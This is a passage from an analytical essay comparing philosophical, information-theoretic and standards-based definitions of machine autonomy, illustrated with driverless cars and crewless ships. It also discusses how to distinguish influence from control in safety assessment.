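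Even with causal interventions, the system and its environment sometimes determine the result jointly, and Bertschinger and colleagues say that the cause then can't be attributed to either alone. An extreme example is a car that follows its intention on green and does the opposite on red. It scores a full bit by the original measure, because predicting the action requires knowing both the light and the intention. It scores 0 by A*, because the intention alone doesn't help predict the action.

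The careful car is a milder case of the same thing, since it goes only when intention and light agree. Ingel and colleagues suggest that autonomy might be better measured by "unique information", which is available only from the system's own state, without knowledge of the environment. By their main method of calculation, the careful car has 0 unique information, and its entire half-bit is joint information. It would then score the same as the car that merely copies the light, which makes this measure even less suitable for judging drivers.

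All these figures also depend on where the analyst draws the line between system and environment. If a city ran both the cars and the signals and treated them as one system, the light would be part of the system's own state, and the copying car's figure would rise from 0 to 1 bit. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that this line, which they took for granted, is less straightforward than it seems. One of their test cases is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that occupies different cells as it moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells marks its boundary.

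### A version based on prediction

In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, Seth (2010) proposes a measure that is easier to apply to recorded data. Granger causality is a statistical test in which one variable "causes" another to the extent that the first helps to predict the second. Seth's "G-autonomy" is the extent to which a variable's own past helps to predict its future, compared with predictions from past states of the environment.

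For a ship, an analyst might first predict the heading from past wind and current alone, then add the ship's own past headings and see how much the prediction errors shrink. A large reduction would mean high G-autonomy. Seth tried the measure on a predator-prey simulation and found that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

The two measures are closely related. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy when the variables follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Transfer entropy from environment to system is I(Sₙ₊₁;Eₙ|Sₙ). Swapping Eₙ and Sₙ gives the formula for A₀, so G-autonomy and the 2008 measure should largely agree in the Gaussian case. However, the details of G-autonomy aren't settled, and Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) argue for reformulating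 it.

Measuring autonomy by whether a system's past helps predict its future also captures things that have little to do with self-government. A barge that has broken its moorings keeps moving for a while after the wind drops because it is heavy. Its past speed therefore helps predict its future speed even after accounting for the wind, so although no person or machine is controlling the barge, it would have some G-autonomy.

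### Autonomy in one respect at a time

Jennings and Wooldridge's definition requires an agent to control its own actions and internal state. Sanchis objects that even humans don't fully control either. A driver can't choose not to sneeze, and she has little control over her heart rate when a lorry pulls out, yet we still regard people as having some autonomy. According to Sanchis, the mistake is treating autonomy as a property of the whole agent.

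The objection is strong against any definition that demands complete control. It is weaker against the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues, under which a person who sneezes can still have a high score. But that score would cover the whole person, so it wouldn't show whether the sneeze or the steering had lowered it.

Sanchis instead proposes "autonomy with regard to an attribute", where an attribute is a simple, well-defined property, such as mobility or the ability to copy oneself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose among several policies for using it, can change policy while running, and doesn't choose deterministically. This definition doesn't require a second agent, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as a relation to others.

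A deterministic component first picks a policy to suit the circumstances, and a random component then keeps, replaces or cancels it. Sanchis argues that the deterministic component alone would make the agent an ordinary program, and the random component alone would make it chaotic. The random component is meant to protect the agent from any recurring form of command, since no input can guarantee a particular response.

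Sanchis built a software agent on this plan. It moved around a network of Linux computers, collected the names of the users logged in to each, and emailed the results to its owner. It could travel in a circuit or jump to a machine at random, and the random component could override the current policy or end the run. Under this definition, a thermostat isn't autonomous at all, while Sanchis classes the agent as autonomous in mobility but not in perception, for which it had only one policy.

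Dividing autonomy by attribute would suit a driverless car, which might choose its own route but take its speed from the city computer. The random component is harder to accept. Chance lowers autonomy in the 2008 measure. If the car that ignores traffic lights did the opposite of what it intended a quarter of the time, its score would fall from 1 bit to about 0.19. Biehl and Polani also find it counterintuitive to treat random events as an agent's actions, though they mention that random number generators can be useful. A random choice between two equally good routes would do no harm. But an engineer wants the car to brake every time a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and by Sanchis's definition a car that does so has no autonomy in braking.

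## Third view: autonomy means setting one's own goals

On the third view, an autonomous being lives under a law it has given itself. This follows the word's Greek roots, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). A car that brakes for every pedestrian lacks autonomy in this sense because its makers wrote the rule it follows.

### Self-rule in people

Kant applied this idea to morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "heteronomy" for obedience to a law imposed from outside, such as by a ruler, a pastor or society, and "autonomy" for obedience to one's own law. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* quotes his phrase for autonomy, "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself".

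Kant also contrasted autonomy with acting under the influence of desires, as *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* points out, so he didn't mean that autonomous people do whatever they like. Someone who breaks a promise out of laziness is therefore heteronomous, although nobody ordered him to break it. A self-given law can also be one that other people wrote, as when a sailor follows the collision rules because she sees why everyone should.

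More recent philosophers of personal autonomy accept that everyone's desires come partly from outside, and try to identify which influences leave a choice one's own. For Gerald Dworkin, autonomous people can reflect on their desires and either accept them or try to change them. He also requires that manipulation or deception not have distorted that reflection, a condition he calls procedural independence. One of his examples is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. Odysseus loses his freedom of movement, but being tied up is what he wanted on reflection.

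John Christman argues, roughly, that a desire is someone's own if she would not reject it after learning how she acquired it. A woman who discovers that she took up sailing because her father loved it probably won't reject her desire to sail. But a recruit would probably reject her desire to join a cult's ship if she learned that the cult had used sleep deprivation to produce it.

On such accounts, outside influence is compatible with autonomy. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb gives a human driver a reason to brake, whereas someone who feeds the driver false satellite positions deceives her. But neither Dworkin's nor Christman's test can be applied to a driverless car, because the car has no opinion about whether it should want to reach the station. *Moral zombies* argues that an entity that can't understand reasons can't govern itself in a morally relevant way.

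Computer scientists who want self-rule in a machine therefore need a different test, usually whether the machine can set or change its goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a system weakly autonomous if it chooses actions under goals from outside, and strongly autonomous if it sets its own goals and values. Others call a similar pair executive and motivational autonomy. According to a commentary, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig reserves "fully autonomous" for an agent that can change its goals, and expects the agent's values to govern those changes. Somebody may have set those values too, so the question of outside influence remains.

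### The definition in the standard

A goal-based definition also appears in the literature on ship safety. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, a paper for a naval architects' conference, define an autonomous system as one capable of changing its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control, or oversight". They cite "IEC 22989", the 2022 vocabulary *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. Apart from one comma, the words they quote match the standard's entry for "autonomy".

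The entry has no notes or examples. ISO/IEC's draft amendment to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) adds entries on generative AI to the same list of terms and leaves this one alone. The neighbouring entries give some help:

- An automated system is one that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention".
- A heteronomous system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight".
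- An AI system produces outputs for "human-defined objectives".

On this view, any AI system starts with objectives from people and becomes autonomous only if it can change its goal or its domain by itself. A driverless car is therefore automated rather than autonomous. The vocabulary also defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity, where many writers would say "autonomous".

In this definition, "external" includes machines, so control by the city computer counts against a car's autonomy just as control by a person would. "Capable" means that the ability is enough, whereas York also expects a machine to have the authority to decide. The terms also leave a gap between autonomy and heteronomy. A thermostat in an empty house isn't autonomous, because it can't change its target temperature. But nobody is intervening or watching, so it is heteronomous only if the original setting counts as continuing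 control.

"Goal" is harder to interpret. Every planner sets smaller goals on the way to a larger one, as when a car decides to change lanes before a turning. If these counted, the definition would admit nearly every driverless car, so it presumably means the goal that the machine started with. Suppose a ship's software abandons its destination and heads for a sheltered bay whenever the waves exceed a limit. On a literal reading of the definition, the ship has changed its goal without outside intervention. But its designers wrote the rule, so by Kant's standard it is still obeying somebody else's law. In this respect, ISO/IEC's definition is less demanding than the philosophical idea behind it.

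### A fully autonomous ship that fails the definition

Barker and colleagues also use "autonomy" in another sense. In their introduction, they describe levels of autonomy as the extent to which a system functions independently of human supervision and control. They then discuss a hypothetical collision avoidance system on a vessel at the highest level, where it makes decisions without human intervention. A neural network identifies objects in camera images, and other inputs such as radar provide a backup. The system then has to find a path towards a destination that complies with the navigation rules and avoids collisions.

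People chose all three objectives, and Barker and colleagues assume that the system doesn't adapt while in service. The ship is thus fully autonomous on their scale, but nothing in the example suggests that it could change its goal or domain, which the definition they quote requires.

Their paper comes closer to that definition when it discusses "Class 3" AI, a category from an IEC technical report for AI whose risk no accepted method can reduce to an acceptable level. Their typical example is an opaque controller that keeps learning in an open environment. They advise against using such AI on its own for safety functions, and suggest restricting its learning in service or having a simpler system check its decisions.

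Even that controller might not set its own goals, since it may change its behaviour every day in pursuit of a reward that engineers fixed at the start. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* makes a similar point about machine learning in general, where people specify the algorithm, the training data and the task. The paper goes too far when it infers that they have "complete supervision". Engineers who choose the data often can't tell what the system has learnt from it, so it can surprise them even if it doesn't set its own goals.

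### SAE International's case against the word

SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation, a standard for road vehicle engineers, avoids the word "autonomous" for several reasons. Robotics and AI researchers long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Over time, people extended it from decision-making to everything the system does, until it meant the same as "automated". This broader use hides whether a vehicle relies on outside communication. SAE International prefers to call vehicles that do "cooperative". Usage also varies, with some people applying "autonomous" only to Level 5, the highest level of driving automation, and others applying it to every level.

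Another reason comes from law, where autonomy means self-governance. According to SAE International, even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users". Its example of Level 5 is a vehicle that can complete any trip on public roads "once programmed with a destination", so somebody still has to choose the destination.

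This wording is from the April 2021 edition. In October 2025, the version that SAE International shares with ISO still used the 2021 text, although it was due for revision. SAE International covers cooperative driving separately in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which first appeared in 2020.

The self-governance argument denies that a driverless car is autonomous because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users. The first reason can't be right, since it would rule out every computer, even one that chose its own purposes. The second is better but needs qualifying. A taxi driver also goes where the passenger asks, and nobody thinks this makes her heteronomous, since she chose the job and can refuse a fare. A driverless car may also refuse a fare if the address lies outside its operational design domain, but its designers decided what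 it would refuse.

### A car with an address and a ship with a route

On the third view, a car sent to an address isn't autonomous, however well it handles the journey. Neither is a crewless ship that follows its owner's route, even if it gives way to every other vessel without help. In both cases, the machine works out how to reach a goal that a person chose.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the car for a different reason. It defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. If the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, the car is "delegated". A machine whose owner wrote its goals but gave up all authority over them would be autonomous. The table compares this test with York's and ISO/IEC's.

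| Machine | York | ISO/IEC | *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car whose owner sets the address and can override the trip | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Delegated |
| Ship that keeps to a set route after its owner has given up all authority over it | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Survey ship that picks its own tasks, but whose owner may recall it | Autonomous | Unclear | Delegated |

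The survey ship's result under ISO/IEC's definition is unclear because an unused power of recall may or may not count as oversight.

A machine that met ISO/IEC's definition would be difficult to approve. Suppose a car's safety case covers one town centre by day, except in heavy rain. After a year of driving, the software calculates that it can cope with heavy rain and deletes the limit. The software might be right, but the safety case contains no evidence about heavy rain, so it no longer covers what the car does. Changing the goal can cause the same problem even if the setting stays the same. If a cargo ship decided to follow other vessels to study them, its hazard analysis would not cover this.

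A machine that narrows its own domain is easier to assess. If a car with a dirty camera starts avoiding fast roads, most of the existing safety evidence still applies, though the assessor would want to know where the car stops and whether it blocks traffic.

An assessor might also approve in advance a method for the car to extend its own limits. The safety case would then have to cover every setting the method could allow. Those settings would in effect be the intended domain from the start, so the car would be choosing within its domain and not modifying it. If the method could go beyond those settings, the car would meet the definition, but its safety case would not cover the result.

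### Whether the definition is too strict to be useful

This definition excludes most of the machines that engineers need to assure, because those machines pursue other people's goals. In its glossary, bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, questions how far a system can choose its "own" goal and how such a goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system. It also points out that the definition contradicts others. Acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, requires an autonomous system to achieve a predetermined goal, and in the ALFUS framework the goals also come from outside the system.

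Most current usage is on bidt's side:

- *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, follows the OECD in describing autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance.
- BSI (2024), in a vocabulary for future flight, defines autonomy through a scale of human oversight and control.
- In a passage from NIST that *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes, a fully autonomous system accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". A machine that redrew its own scope would go beyond this.
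- *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, allows people to give a fully autonomous vehicle its destination address.

Papers that start from the goal-based meaning don't always keep to it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes ISO/IEC's definition as an example of defining autonomy as "the absence of human oversight", a description that leaves out the definition's reference to changing goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) starts with the philosophical idea of deciding one's own goals and infers from it, with the word "hence", the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. But the absence of intervention doesn't follow from deciding one's own goals, and it can exist without it. A washing machine, for example, runs without intervention but doesn't decide any of its goals.

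If a law imposed duties on the makers of "autonomous" vehicles and used ISO/IEC's definition, a company could truthfully say that the law doesn't apply to its driverless taxis, because their goals and domain are fixed. The drafters could avoid this by writing "automated" instead, which would fit ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

The argument for the exclusion is that it prevents overclaiming. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), SAE International's magazine, reported that engineers who work on automation regard "autonomous" as misleading because it can suggest near self-governance. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, says that the word can also mean "self-responsible". In that sense, people can't be responsible for the system's behaviour and needn't monitor it. A passenger who takes the word that way may stop watching the road in a car that still needs a driver. After a collision,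 a manufacturer might deflect blame by saying that the car made its own choice.

This is a good reason not to call today's cars and ships autonomous in advertisements or manuals. It is a weaker reason for ISO/IEC's definition, because passengers don't consult standards to learn what a word means. The magazine reported that the public took to "autonomous" quickly, although engineers had rejected it. SAE International uses another word, which avoids the overclaim and still leaves the machines inside the standard.

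ISO/IEC's definition is more useful as a question about a particular machine. An assessor can ask whether anything on board, such as a component that learns in service, could change the machine's limits or goal without approval. If so, the safety case needs evidence that something will prevent the change or keep it within assessed limits.

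## Fourth view: autonomy is always from someone, for some task

On the fourth view, every claim about autonomy must specify whom the system is autonomous from and for what task. For example, an assessor who asks whether a ship could change its destination without its owner's approval is asking about the ship's autonomy from its owner in choosing a destination.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, developed this view. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, claims that autonomy is a relational concept, and treats autonomy from the environment separately from autonomy from other agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, tie the relation to a particular goal and to a resource that the agent needs for it. If the agent isn't autonomous in that respect, it is dependent. The most compact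 statement comes from a set of lecture slides by Castelfranchi (2011), *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*:

- X is autonomous from Y, but perhaps not from Z.
- X is autonomous from Y in one context, but perhaps not in another.
- X is autonomous from Y in achieving one goal or performing one action, but perhaps not for others.

A complete claim might be that the crewless ship is autonomous from the operator ashore, for steering, in the open strait. Replacing "steering" with "repairs" or "the open strait" with "the harbour" may make the claim false.

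### Dependence as the opposite of autonomy

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, leave autonomy to later work but give a formal definition of dependence. A task τ is a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the goal it should achieve. Pow(X, τ, c, t) is true if agent X has the ability and resources to achieve g by doing α in context c at time t. LoPow, a lack of power, is the negation of Pow. Then X depends on Y when

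ObjDep(X, Y, τ, c, t) = LoPow(X, τ, c, t) and Pow(Y, τ, c, t)

In words, X can't do the task and Y can. Suppose the ship can't berth in a strong crosswind but the operator can berth it from the shore. The ship then depends on her for berthing in that wind, though not on a calm day.

Whether an agent "can" do a task is a matter of probability here. It can if its chance of success is above some high threshold, and it can't if its chance is below a lower one. Between the two, the answer is uncertain. If a ship berths safely 95 times in 100, somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough to say it doesn't need the operator.

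A machine can also be wrong about what it can do, and Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish an agent's real dependence from the dependence it believes it has. A car might wrongly calculate that it can get through a flooded underpass, and so never call the remote office. Another might call about a puddle it could have driven through without help. The first error is more dangerous, but anyone who measured autonomy by counting calls for help would rate the first car as more autonomous.

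Castelfranchi points out that dependence passes from one party to the next only when the tasks are connected. If the ship depends on the operator for berthing, and she depends on a satellite company to transmit her steering commands, then the ship depends on the company for berthing. If she depends on a café for her lunch, the ship doesn't depend on the café, because her lunch isn't connected to the berthing.

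The formula gives an odd result when nobody can do the task. A gale, for example, may leave both the ship and the operator unable to berth it. The ship then doesn't depend on her for berthing, because she can't do it either. If every agent is either autonomous or dependent, the ship is autonomous from her in a task it can't perform. It seems better to require that an autonomous agent can do the task.

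Ability is also different from permission. In a commentary published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), Castelfranchi says that an agent may be autonomous in perception or planning but not in its freedom to act. For example, a ship might be able to berth itself in a port that does not allow it to do so.

### Autonomy from the environment and from other agents

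This theory doesn't require a machine to ignore its surroundings. Castelfranchi contrasts real agents with mere causes, such as rain or cold, and with systems that give a fixed response to each stimulus. An agent's response depends on what the stimulus means for its goal, and it acts unless the goal is already satisfied. The car at the crossing brakes only because its software interprets the shape at the kerb as a pedestrian. If the shape were a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus, the car should drive on. Castelfranchi also stresses the role of prediction. The car brakes to avoid a collision that its software predicts.

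The current in the strait pushes the ship sideways whatever the ship's goals are, so the ship isn't autonomous from the current in how far it drifts. But the ship's correction depends on its planned route, so it is autonomous from the current in choosing a heading. Even a thermostat, which doesn't predict anything, has a little of this autonomy, since a reading of 18 °C starts the heating if the target is 21 °C but not if the target is 17 °C.

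Other agents pose a different problem because they can try to change the machine's beliefs or goals. In his 1995 paper, Castelfranchi describes a "double filter" against such influence. An agent controls its beliefs by checking whether information is relevant and credible, and it can't be bribed or threatened into believing something. A gunman might force a captain to steer towards a reef, but his threat won't make her believe that the water there is deep. An agent controls its goals by adopting someone else's goal only when doing so serves one of its own.

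In the commentary that Duch and colleagues published, Castelfranchi calls control over beliefs "autonomy in believing", which he says requires independent sources of information. A ship that gets its position only from satellites has no such autonomy from someone who forges their signals, but it gains some if it also checks the position against its radar and depth soundings.

### Choosing how and choosing what

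An agent with executive autonomy chooses how to pursue a goal, while one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. Castelfranchi regards motivational autonomy as the complete form, which brings him close to the third view. But he still counts executive autonomy as a lesser kind, whereas ISO/IEC's definition doesn't count it at all. On his account, a car that plans its own route to an address has executive autonomy from its passenger.

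Executive autonomy comes in degrees. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) links the autonomy of an agent that acts for someone else to the level of delegation. A car has more of this autonomy when a passenger asks only to go to the station than when the passenger also asks to go by the old bridge. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi) applies the same idea to agents whose level of autonomy changes with the situation. For example, a car might choose any route by day but keep to a few approved roads at night.

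### Obeying an order and remaining autonomous

Castelfranchi argues that an agent can follow an order without giving up its autonomy, and he explains this with the idea of goal adoption. X adopts Y's goal when X comes to have the goal because it believes Y has it. X then keeps the goal only while it believes Y still has it.

Suppose that a port authority tells the captain of a crewed ship to slow down because divers are working nearby. She takes on the goal of passing slowly, and drops it when the authority reports that the divers have left. She may have any of three kinds of motive:

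- An altruistic motive, if she simply doesn't want the divers to get hurt.
- An instrumental motive, if she wants to keep her licence. Castelfranchi compares this to Adam Smith's butcher, who supplies our dinner out of regard for his own interest.
- A cooperative motive, if she and the port share a goal, such as keeping the channel open, and each needs the other to achieve it.

In each case she has a reason of her own to obey, and she could refuse. Castelfranchi requires both when someone adopts an order or a norm. He contrasts adopted goals with goals that somebody writes into an agent from outside, which leave the agent no real choice.

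The port influenced the captain, who would have gone faster without the message. But the message slowed the ship only because she believed it, had a motive to act on it and chose to do so. If the port could throttle the engine by radio, the ship would also slow down, but the captain would have adopted nothing. The theory therefore allows for influence without control, even if borderline cases need a more exact test. Such influence may still be harmful. A port that invented the divers would also work through the captain's beliefs, and Castelfranchi discusses influence and manipulation under one heading.

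Castelfranchi and Falcone add that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it. A captain who follows a vessel traffic service gives up some choice about when to enter a channel. In return, she learns what is coming round the headland and depends less on other ships to announce themselves.

### The relation applied to the car and the ship

The table fills in the relation for the two encounters, along with the roadworks and the harbour.

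| Kind of input | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Autonomous from the wet tarmac in when it brakes, but not in how far it then travels | Autonomous from the current in choosing a heading, but not in how far it drifts |
| Behaviour of other agents | Autonomous from the pedestrian in how it avoids a collision, but not in when it can proceed | Autonomous from the other ship in planning a turn, but not in passing safely, since the other ship could turn towards it |
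| Rules and official instructions | Autonomous from the traffic authority in how gently it stops at a red light, but not in whether it stops | Autonomous from the rule-makers in how far it turns, but not in whether it gives way |
| Help or orders from the machine's own operators | Autonomous from the remote assistant in steering round the roadworks, but not in deciding to go round | Autonomous from the operator in steering through the strait, but not in the harbour after she takes the helm |
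| Hostile inputs | Autonomous from the vandal in working out the speed limit only if a stored map can expose the altered sign | Autonomous from the forger in finding its position only if radar or soundings can expose the false signal |

Most cells contain both a yes and a no, which a single label for the whole machine would hide. The cell about the operator is based on the disputed assumption that her unused power to intervene in the strait doesn't count against the ship's autonomy.

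### Why independence is the wrong thing to maximise

On this view, autonomy is a list of separate relations, but *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues against trying to make a machine independent in as many of them as possible. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Giving a machine too much freedom for its abilities is over-trust, and giving it too little is under-reliance. The paper's example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so costly.

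A machine that scores high on both still isn't useful if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or will do next. Bradshaw and colleagues compare such a machine to a colleague who can do every task alone but can't coordinate with anyone. They also point out that people think of a Navy SEAL, a member of a US special operations force, as highly autonomous, although he relies on his team for anything one person can't do. In their view, engineers should build machines that can work alone when necessary and also work interdependently with people.

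Bradshaw and colleagues' evidence includes the most challenging deployments up to 2013, such as military drones, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites. Skilled people had crucial roles in nearly all of them. Bradshaw and colleagues say that joint work was, or should have been, part of the mission, and that the machines' shortcomings were not the only reason for these roles. They accept that minimising human involvement makes sense in some factory jobs.

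The car at the roadworks illustrates this point. An engineer could make it more independent by removing its link to the remote office, but it would then either wait behind the closed lane or go round without advice. Neither is an improvement. A better car would detect that it needed help, send a clear question and stay safely stopped until someone answered.

Such a design creates what Falcone and Castelfranchi call mutual dependence, in which two agents need each other for the same goal. In the harbour, the operator needs the ship's cameras and the ship needs her judgement to berth safely, so neither gains if the other fails. In an exchange, each side has a different goal and may benefit from cheating.

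Bradshaw and colleagues make a good case against independence as a general goal, but they rely on examples and studies of how automation changes people's work and don't compare accident rates. Interdependence also creates new ways to fail. A ship that needs both an operator and a radio link can't berth if either is missing. Engineers do want independence for some tasks, such as reaching a fallback state after the link fails.

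### Whether the relation settles disputes

Some disputes about autonomy disappear once both sides say whom the machine is autonomous from and for which task. Two engineers who disagree about whether the city computer takes away the cars' autonomy can both be right if one is talking about the route and the other about the speed.

But defining autonomy as a relation doesn't determine which details matter. The self-driving test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to specifying what a vehicle must be autonomous from and for which task, but Parliament could have required independence from radio links as well as from individuals. The case for or against that requirement would rest on safety and cost, and couldn't come from a theory of autonomy.

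Bradshaw and colleagues report that Michael Luck and his colleagues were dissatisfied with relative definitions and wanted to define autonomy as generating one's own goals. Their dissatisfaction is understandable, because almost anything is independent of something. Even a lamp-post stands up without help from passers-by. Castelfranchi can exclude the lamp-post because it has no goals, but a thermostat is harder to exclude. Bradshaw and colleagues say that a thermostat has an admirable degree of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness in its limited task. They reject the idea of a machine that is autonomous without qualification, since no machine or person can perform competently in every situation.

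Specifying whom a machine is autonomous from, and for what task, mostly narrows disputes rather than settling them. This still helps an assessor, who can test whether a ship can berth in a given wind without the operator, but not whether it is autonomous in general.

### Machines that cannot refuse

The account of goal adoption fits machines less well. If a passenger asks for the station and then falls seriously ill, a human taxi driver would probably head for a hospital, because she no longer believes that the passenger wants to go to the station. A driverless car that only stores the address would continue to the station. It has the passenger's goal but hasn't adopted it in Castelfranchi's sense, because its route doesn't depend on what the passenger now wants.

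If a car's makers wrote the rule to stop at red lights as an absolute limit, the car can't refuse to stop. Stopping is then a goal that someone outside the car gave it. The car and a captain who obeys the port are both following instructions, but only the captain is still autonomous about whether to follow them.

Engineers could build something closer to adoption. A ship's software might check each order against its charts and refuse any that would put the ship on the rocks. Avoiding the rocks would serve as its motive. The designers would have supplied that motive, but it could still count, because Castelfranchi lists engineered motives beside those that evolution gives to animals. The relational theory doesn't settle whether the motive is really the ship's own, which was also a problem for the third view.

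An assessor can use the rest of the theory without answering that question, because dependence, context and task can all be described without motives. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz go further in *Autonomy Reconsidered* and describe an agent's autonomy as the set of algorithms it can perform, a description that doesn't mention what the agent wants.

The power to refuse isn't always desirable. A ship is safer if it rejects an order to steer onto the rocks, at least if its charts are right. But if the operator sends an emergency stop because she has seen a swimmer that the sensors missed, a ship that weighs the order against its own motives may keep going.

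## Where influence ends and control begins

If an operator ashore presses the emergency stop because she has seen a swimmer, most people would say she is controlling the ship. If the ship's own camera detects the swimmer instead, the ship may stop in the same place, but few people would say the swimmer is controlling it. The first view of autonomy relies on this difference, because the University of York's definition excludes human control but permits influence. Anyone applying that definition needs a way to distinguish control from influence.

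### Causes that are not control

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, argues that causation differs from control, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as examples. An archer causes an arrow's whole flight but can't correct it after it leaves the bow, whereas someone flying a model aircraft by radio can correct its course until it lands. A car's programmer resembles the archer if the software never changes after the sale. A company that sends the car new software every week is more like the person with the radio, although its corrections arrive slowly.

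The distinction between influence and control partly answers Russell and Norvig's concern about machines that rely on their designers' knowledge. The designer of such a machine caused its behaviour but may no longer control it.

Control also differs from pushing. In *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, Winning quotes MacKay's (1964) criterion that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all its energy. The current in the strait supplies the energy that carries the hull sideways, so it moves the ship without controlling it. A radio command carries almost no energy but can redirect the engines' full power.

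However, the light that reaches the car's camera from a pedestrian also carries almost no energy, and it triggers the brakes. Winning adds that control needs a systematic relationship between the condition detected and the effect. The pedestrian's case meets this requirement too, since the car brakes whenever someone steps out. These conditions identify the car's braking system as the controller of its wheels, but they don't show whether anyone outside the car is using that system for their own ends.

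### Four tests

Four tests each draw the line in a different place:

- On the purpose test, control is what IMO calls "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". What matters is what the outside party is trying to do.
- The range test comes from Dennett's book *Elbow Room* (1984), as Principles into Practice's *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* quotes it. One party controls a thing if and only if it can put that thing into any state it chooses from the thing's "normal range of states".
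- On the authority test, an outside party controls a machine if the machine has a duty to comply. York's commentary points this way, because it expects an autonomous machine to have the authority to decide.
- On the refusal test, an outside party controls a machine if the machine can't decline on safety grounds. This resembles Castelfranchi's contrast between an order that an agent could violate and a goal that somebody imposes on it.

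Principles into Practice divides Dennett's definition of control into two parts, an intention about what the thing should do and the ability to make it do that. Citing Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), it adds that a controller has to know how to exert control. A visitor at a ship's remote helm might want to berth the ship, but he isn't in control of it if he doesn't know which lever works the thrusters.

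An operator who watches a ship for a whole voyage without touching anything can pass the range test, which concerns what someone could do, but fail the purpose test, which concerns what they actually do.

People in different trades may use different tests for control without noticing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a military definition of control as "the authority exercised by a commander" over the activities of subordinate organisations. It also quotes an engineering textbook in which the aim of a control system is to make an output "behave in a desired way by manipulating some input". A naval officer and a control engineer could therefore agree on every fact about a crewless ship and still disagree about who controls it.

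### Seven cases

The results depend on the law and on how engineers design the machines, so the table below makes some assumptions:

- The law obliges the car to obey a police officer and the ship to obey a vessel traffic service, but both machines can refuse an instruction that would cause a collision.
- The car compares the remote adviser's path with its own options and takes whichever it rates safest.
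- The scheduling software sets the car's exact speed, and the car can't depart from it.
- The ship finds its position from satellites alone, and the forger wants this particular ship to leave its route.

| Case | Purpose | Range | Authority | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out by accident | Influence | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| A pedestrian steps out to stop the car | Control | Control of whether the car moves | Influence | Influence |
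| A police officer signals to the car | Control | Control of movement through the junction | Control | Influence |
| A vessel traffic service instructs the ship | Control | Control of when the ship enters the channel | Control | Influence |
| A remote adviser suggests a path | Control | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Scheduling software sets the car's speed | Control | Control of speed | Control | Control |
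| A forger sends a false position | Control | Control of where the ship goes | Influence | Control |

All four tests agree on only two cases. The accidental pedestrian influences the car, and the scheduling software controls it. But they agree about the software only if the car can't depart from its set speed, and no assessor should approve that design, because the car couldn't brake for a pedestrian. If the car may go slower than the software tells it to, then on the refusal test the software only influences it, and the accidental pedestrian is the only case on which all four tests agree.

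The purpose test is too broad for York's definition, which York wants to include machines that share decisions with people. The remote adviser acts on purpose to get the car past the roadworks, so the test counts her advice as control. The test also makes a car's autonomy depend on a stranger's intentions. If two pedestrians stepped off the kerb in the same way, one absent-mindedly and one to stop the car, the car would brake identically for both, but under the test it would lose its autonomy only in the second case.

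Purpose still matters to an assessor, because people with a purpose adapt. In Winning's terms, an open-ended controller selects whatever intervention suits the situation, while a closed-ended one has a fixed relation between input and output. If the car steers round someone who wants to stop it, he can move to the middle of the lane or put a traffic cone there, which a distracted pedestrian won't do.

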